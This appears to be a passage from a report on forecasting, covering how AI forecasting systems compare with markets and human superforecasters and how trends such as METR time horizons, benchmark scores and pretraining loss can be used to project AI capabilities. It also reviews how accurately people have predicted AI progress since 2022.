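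Dominus calculated that a forecaster who simply submitted the price shown would score 70.9 on the index. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that score, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date, which is harder to beat because it reflects ten more days of news. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was reliably better. With so many entries, a few will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus used a stricter standard of proof to account for the number of tests.

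Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested on their own, both beat the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these separate tests fair because others had singled out the two beforehand. This reason is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for leading on market questions, and Dominus's test probably includes many of the same questions.

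Simple systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own plain models, which have no access to news, both with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had copied the price exactly. These scores are weak evidence about a system such as Cassi's, which does its own research. A system's forecast may also be close to the market price because the system read the same news as the traders.

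Alur and colleagues provide better evidence that AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't. They tested Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The combination would not have improved accuracy if the system had only copied the market price.

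A *Financial Times* test was less favourable to AI. According to Good Judgment, it compared an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only equalled the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI system at one point fell below 90%. However, the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers only about a dozen decisions, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result.

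Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts that founders of AI forecasting companies have offered trading profits as evidence of their systems' accuracy. These profits are self-reported. They could show that a system beats the market, but outsiders would need a complete record of its trades, including losses, to rule out luck.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

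FutureEval avoids ForecastBench's main weakness because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament held from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose ten professionals for their record on its platform, and they answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

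Metaculus selects the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals do not answer. Otherwise, it would be picking bots that had been lucky on the very questions used for the comparison. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and then compares the teams. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

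For example, if the bots gave the event 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
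| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (two-sided p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it, and a score of −1.25 means about 99%. The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four tournaments, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin in the contests held in 2025 but not in the two held in 2026, contrary to Good Judgment's July 2026 statement that they had done so in every contest.

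The professionals won again in the summer, but by an even smaller margin. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that neither their lead nor the change since the spring was statistically significant. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be several points better than the other.

In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots scored worse than the professionals on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because there were only 27 numerical questions and 9 multiple-choice ones. Its software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability in the permitted range, which prevents the bots' worst mistakes on those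 questions.

Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking in the summer. The two teams can still perform equally well, because combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. The professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments, so their mistakes may have been more alike. The ranking also penalises bots that miss questions through technical faults, because it adds up points over all questions. In the spring, one bot averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, about the same as the fifth-best professional, but it finished fifteenth.

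Adding bots to a team doesn't keep improving its forecasts. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger ones did worse as weaker bots diluted the forecast. A ministry that averaged the forecasts of every bot on the market would probably do worse than one that first checked the bots' records and combined a few good ones. The ministry might not need to buy them from a large company, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring.

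General-purpose models are still somewhat behind specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts the gap at about six months and expects models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. It also says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. For the teams, the FutureEval results support the claim of equal performance but do not yet show AI beating top humans.

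### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus has long entered its own simple bots. They placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in autumn 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks overstate how well the bots did, because many people answer only a few questions. Among entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the spring bot came 33rd of 54.

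Specialised bots have done much better. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus is running another Cup until 1 January 2027.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville explains the change by saying that AI forecasters can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans.

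Each Cup has so few questions that luck plays a large part in who wins, and de Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches. Like FutureEval, the Cup results show that the best bots compete at the top level, but they can't show whether bots or humans forecast better.

### Why backtests are weaker evidence

Most early claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests, which test forecasts on past events. The strongest claim was for the AIA Forecaster. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, but the difference was not statistically significant.

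Information from after the forecast date can leak to the forecaster. Bridgewater estimated that this affected 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results, but that figure covers only leaks that someone could spot in those results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes other leaks that are harder to see.

When a model is tested on past events, the choice of questions can give away information about the outcomes. Suppose researchers in 2025 use that year's news to write questions for a model whose knowledge ends in 2024. A company that shut down at the end of 2024 will get little coverage in 2025, so the researchers are unlikely to write questions about its 2025 results. A question about a company's 2025 results is therefore a clue that the company survived, and a real forecaster in 2024 would not have had that clue.

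Deadlines can have the same effect. In 2026, a backtest can include the question of whether a president will leave office before 2030 only if the president has already left, because otherwise the answer is still unknown. Every such question in the test would resolve to "yes", so a model could do well on them by always answering "yes". Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed when the test takes place.

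Search engines can also leak later information through their choice of results, even with a date limit. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a search returned an article about how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Deleting pages with late dates would not solve this, because the ranking of the remaining pages can still reflect later events.

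Researchers also cannot rely on telling a model to ignore what it knows. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models asked to pretend not to know the outcomes scored 52% differently from models that didn't know them. The review also describes a 2024 system that seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The system led only after a statistical correction that its developers had not applied to the crowd, and other researchers could not reproduce the result on different questions.

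Developers can still use backtests to compare two versions of a system, since leakage may affect both similarly. But backtests are weak evidence that a system equals the best human forecasters. The AIA Forecaster also did well on live questions, but there were only 64, and its developers compared it with market prices rather than superforecasters. ForecastBench and FutureEval have since provided better evidence that AI forecasters had caught up.

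### What kinds of questions the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events only weeks or months away. The spring FutureEval questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench includes some forecasts for dates years ahead, but these can't affect the scores until those dates arrive. Half of its market questions are also close to settled when forecasters see them, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

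A forecaster can also fail to foresee a rare event and still get a good average score. Suppose that two forecasters answer 100 questions and only one of the events happens. The first gives every event a 2% chance. The second does the same, except that it gives 50% to the event that happens. A decision-maker would much prefer the second forecaster, but their average Brier scores differ by only 0.007, a third of the margin by which Cassi's system beat the market. Under Metaculus's logarithmic score, which penalises the miss more heavily, the first forecaster would trail the second by an average of 3.2 points per question, more than the professionals' lead in the spring.

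The tests also need questions that a public source will settle. Even with professional question writers, Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Many questions governments want answered, such as whether an ally's commitment is weakening, have no agreed source to settle them, so tournaments cannot show how accurate AI forecasters are on them.

Forecasters in these tests work from public information, which suits systems that read quickly. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that people will keep an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing, because machines rely on past data. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It has proposed a contest in which decision-makers would nominate the questions, forecasters would update their answers over different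 time horizons, and anyone could follow the results.

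## What can trends in measurements say about coming AI capabilities?

Any forecast of AI capabilities has to start from measurements of existing systems. Trends in these measurements are a useful guide to general progress over the next year or so, although the pace sometimes changes without warning. They are less useful for predicting when a system will be able to do a particular job outside a test.

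### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement is an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

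log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If *b* is 0.7, halving the task length twice raises the log-odds of success by 1.4, so the system should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A system's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

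### Extrapolating a time horizon

If *h*₀ is the time horizon today and it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In March 2025 the leading model in METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. If we round the March 2025 figure to one hour and project 20 months ahead to November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 47 hours.

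*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours and a current doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months, so anyone who had relied on the seven-month trend would have greatly underestimated the increase. However, METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, so the gap between 27 hours and either prediction reflects a change in the test as well as the pace of progress.

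Planners more often want to know when a system will reach some threshold *H*. Rearranging the formula gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

Suppose a regulator is concerned about systems that can complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the 3.6-month trend reaches that threshold after about 9 months, in August 2027, and the seven-month trend reaches it after about 18 months, in May 2028. If the regulator needs nine months to make a rule, it has to start immediately under the 3.6-month trend but can wait nine months under the seven-month trend.

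An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time, especially for distant thresholds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human timings were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That error of 1.2 doublings would move the regulator's date by about four months on the faster trend.

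The doubling time also depends on which period a forecaster uses. When METR (2026) updated its test in January 2026, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days, but recent models were improving much faster. A forecaster can't decide from statistics alone which period is the better guide, because that depends on why progress sped up and whether the cause will last.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

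The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so the data cannot show whether or when growth will level off.

### When the test changes

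METR has repeatedly had to replace its tasks because they became too easy for AI systems. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. It had added longer ones in January, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a system solves nearly every task in the set, its measured time horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. Adding more long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

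A new set of tasks can change the apparent pace of AI progress even if the systems stay the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven systems on METR's original test and its January 2026 version. Each doubling on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A seven-month doubling time on the old test would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one. With only seven systems, the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1.0, which would make almost no difference, to 1.4.

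The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

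Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and outside that range they found a nearly steady relationship between task length and difficulty. They warn that longer tasks may not follow this relationship, but the regulator's calculation assumes they will, since it extends the trend from 27 hours to 160.

### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most AI benchmarks report the percentage a model gets right. If a few questions are easy, a few are very hard and most are in between, scores follow an S-curve as models improve. They rise slowly while models can answer only the easy questions, quickly as models become good enough for the large middle group, and slowly again when only the hardest questions remain.

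Log-odds make the steps on this curve easier to compare. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds of a correct answer roughly double, from 0.020 to 0.042. When it rises from 10% to 20%, the odds a little more than double, from 0.111 to 0.250. The log-odds rise by 0.71 and 0.81, so the two steps are about the same size on this scale, although one adds 2 percentage points and the other 10.

Here is what happens to a score that starts at 2% if its log-odds rise by exactly 2 each year:

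| Year | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 98% |

A forecaster should extrapolate the log-odds and convert the result back into a percentage. A forecaster who instead extended the first year's percentage rise in a straight line would expect 24% in year 2, less than half the actual score, and one who looked only at the last two years might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

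This works badly at very low scores. On a test with 100 questions, the difference between 2% and 4% is two correct answers, which could easily be luck. Forecasters also have to allow for guessing, which earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and for mistakes in the answer key, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Scores are most informative in the middle of the range, but in the example above the model passes through most of it in two years. Forecasters soon need a harder test and a way to connect it to the old one.

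### Putting models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connected 38 benchmarks by using models that had taken several of them. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, related by

score = sigmoid(*α*(*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%. *α* is larger for benchmarks whose questions are similar in difficulty, because scores on them rise more steeply with capability. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the 1,324 known scores of 179 models.

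On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-4.5 and 88% for GPT-5. The scale also allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models' results link their tests.

The method does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a capability of about 4.4. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and used this to convert their 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

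Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, extending the trend using only data from before September 2024 and comparing it with what happened over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. It missed the speed-up from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model. The researchers chose a start date just as these models were arriving, to make the test as hard as possible. The backtest shows that a trend line can miss the effect of a new training method. The miss was small in this case, but a single backtest at such a moment cannot show how large the errors usually are.

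A single number per model also hides important differences between its capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. A government interested in a particular capability would do better to look at tests of that capability as well.

Another objection is that the units may not be equal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same amount of extra heat. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better it is. The straight line in Ho and colleagues' results partly reflects their choice of S-curve. Another formula could rank the models in the same order but make progress appear to speed up or slow down. The line may still help predict scores,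 but it is weaker evidence about how fast capability itself is growing.

### Gaps in the public record

Developers can base forecasts on the resources that go into a model as well as on earlier models' scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) shows that a simple formula can predict scores on several popular benchmarks from the amount of computing used in training. The formula applies to models trained with the same ratio of text to model size. Developers can keep that ratio fixed, but outsiders usually don't know how much computing was used.

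Costa planned to forecast AI milestones by relating capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but found that outsiders have little data for this. Of the 62 systems in the public records Costa assembled, which run up to August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had time horizons, but 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

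The results also came mostly from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the record (73%). If METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, all 52 results will tend to share the error, so comparing them can't reveal it the way comparing results from independent laboratories could.

Costa concludes that a forecast of AI progress that gives a date is also a claim about the tests it relies on, so forecasters should state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, and what software and computing budget the AI system had. Costa also recommends using several kinds of measurement, including field experiments, and testing forecasting methods on past data under rules fixed in advance.

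Costa picked the audit's 62 systems for their historical importance and for the planned analysis, so the percentages describe that collection and not all AI systems. With only seven systems, the audit can't separate the effect of more compute on time horizons from the effects of better algorithms, better data and longer running times. The comparison of METR's two tests could reliably detect only a distortion of about 25% or more, and detecting one of 10% would take about 31 systems. The audit also leaves out private data, so laboratories may be able to make better forecasts than the public record allows.

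### Recognising a break in the trend

A break in trend is easier to see in hindsight than as it happens. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. In simulations, their method for detecting such breaks usually caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed.

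A 38% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when real breaks are rare. If a real break had a 10% chance of occurring in a given period and the method always caught it, only about 23% of alarms would be genuine (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

A break in the industry's trend may also reflect a change at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, looks at each laboratory separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, the late-2025 break does not show that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

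In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outside forecasters can't examine it.

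### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published another kind of measurement in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, the loss on that piece is −ln(*p*). A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. The average loss over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

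OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

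One possible explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

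The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, whereas AI-driven research could keep it falling quickly. The data after the break cover only a few months, too few to show which explanation is right. Loss curves from other companies could help, since a catch-up at OpenAI would not affect them. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the break is less clear. The companies used different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

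Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, did not speed up when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks with little change in its loss. The balance between this kind of improvement and improvement in loss has varied over time.

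In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write software. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed the loss. Kaplan still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed much of the progress from reasoning models, and might now expect a jump in capabilities that has not appeared on other measures.

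### From a test score to useful work

A higher score matters to a decision-maker only if the system also gets better at work people need done. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote changes to real software projects that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that checks whether the software works. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

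METR's tasks also have clearer instructions and criteria for success than most jobs. The people METR times are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

Progress has been slower to appear on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on METR's November results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

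The research group Epoch AI found a similar limit when it studied whether AI progress had sped up. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but time horizons differed widely between areas.

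*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores, and critics have objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

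Even so, a gap of this size would matter. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if time horizons in real work grew as fast as those on tests, they would trail by 18 months with a 3.6-month doubling time and by almost three years with a seven-month one. Naam found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October 2026, which would lengthen the delay. A tax authority that wants to know when AI could handle its casework should therefore not take the date directly from METR's trend. It could give each new model the same sample of past cases, have its own inspectors judge the results, and extrapolate from those.

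## How well have people predicted AI progress?

Most people who have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022 underestimated its pace, especially on benchmarks and in mathematics. Superforecasters, who have the best human record of predicting world events, were among the least accurate. The most accurate forecasters mostly assumed that the fastest recent trend would continue.

### The 2022 tournament

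Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Several concerned AI, including how well language models would do on three benchmarks and when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

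| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Because the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen as well as AI, their greater accuracy on AI may be due as much to optimism as to knowledge.

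Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit such rules. Even so, anyone testing a machine forecaster should compare it with a trend line as well as with people.

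An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had also underestimated benchmark progress, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A survey that came close

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 replies. Most came from people early in their careers in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

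| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was easier than it looks in the table because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score to 24%. Respondents were also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13 (a score of 1 matches human experts).

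The forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, where the score rose almost twice as far, measured in log-odds, as the median respondent expected. Some respondents had based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many reasonably argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training,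 and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate, with some too low and others too high. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for these questions.

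### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It has surveyed them in waves since the summer of 2025. The institute has also begun asking them to revise earlier answers, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains.

Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but AI has already passed many of the panel's forecasts for later years. Todd (2026) gives several examples in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of it, yet predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end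 of 2026, again well above the average, but the best system reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030.

Most of the panel expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economy-wide output or employment.

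The AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was far closer to the actual result than the forecast of a panel that answered months later. They were unusually bullish about AI, which helped their accuracy in 2025. But within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

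Todd also compares groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

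Todd attributes the slow forecasts, including Todd's own, to two mistakes, one of which was giving too much weight to an older trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the speed-up of 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but progress continued at the new pace.

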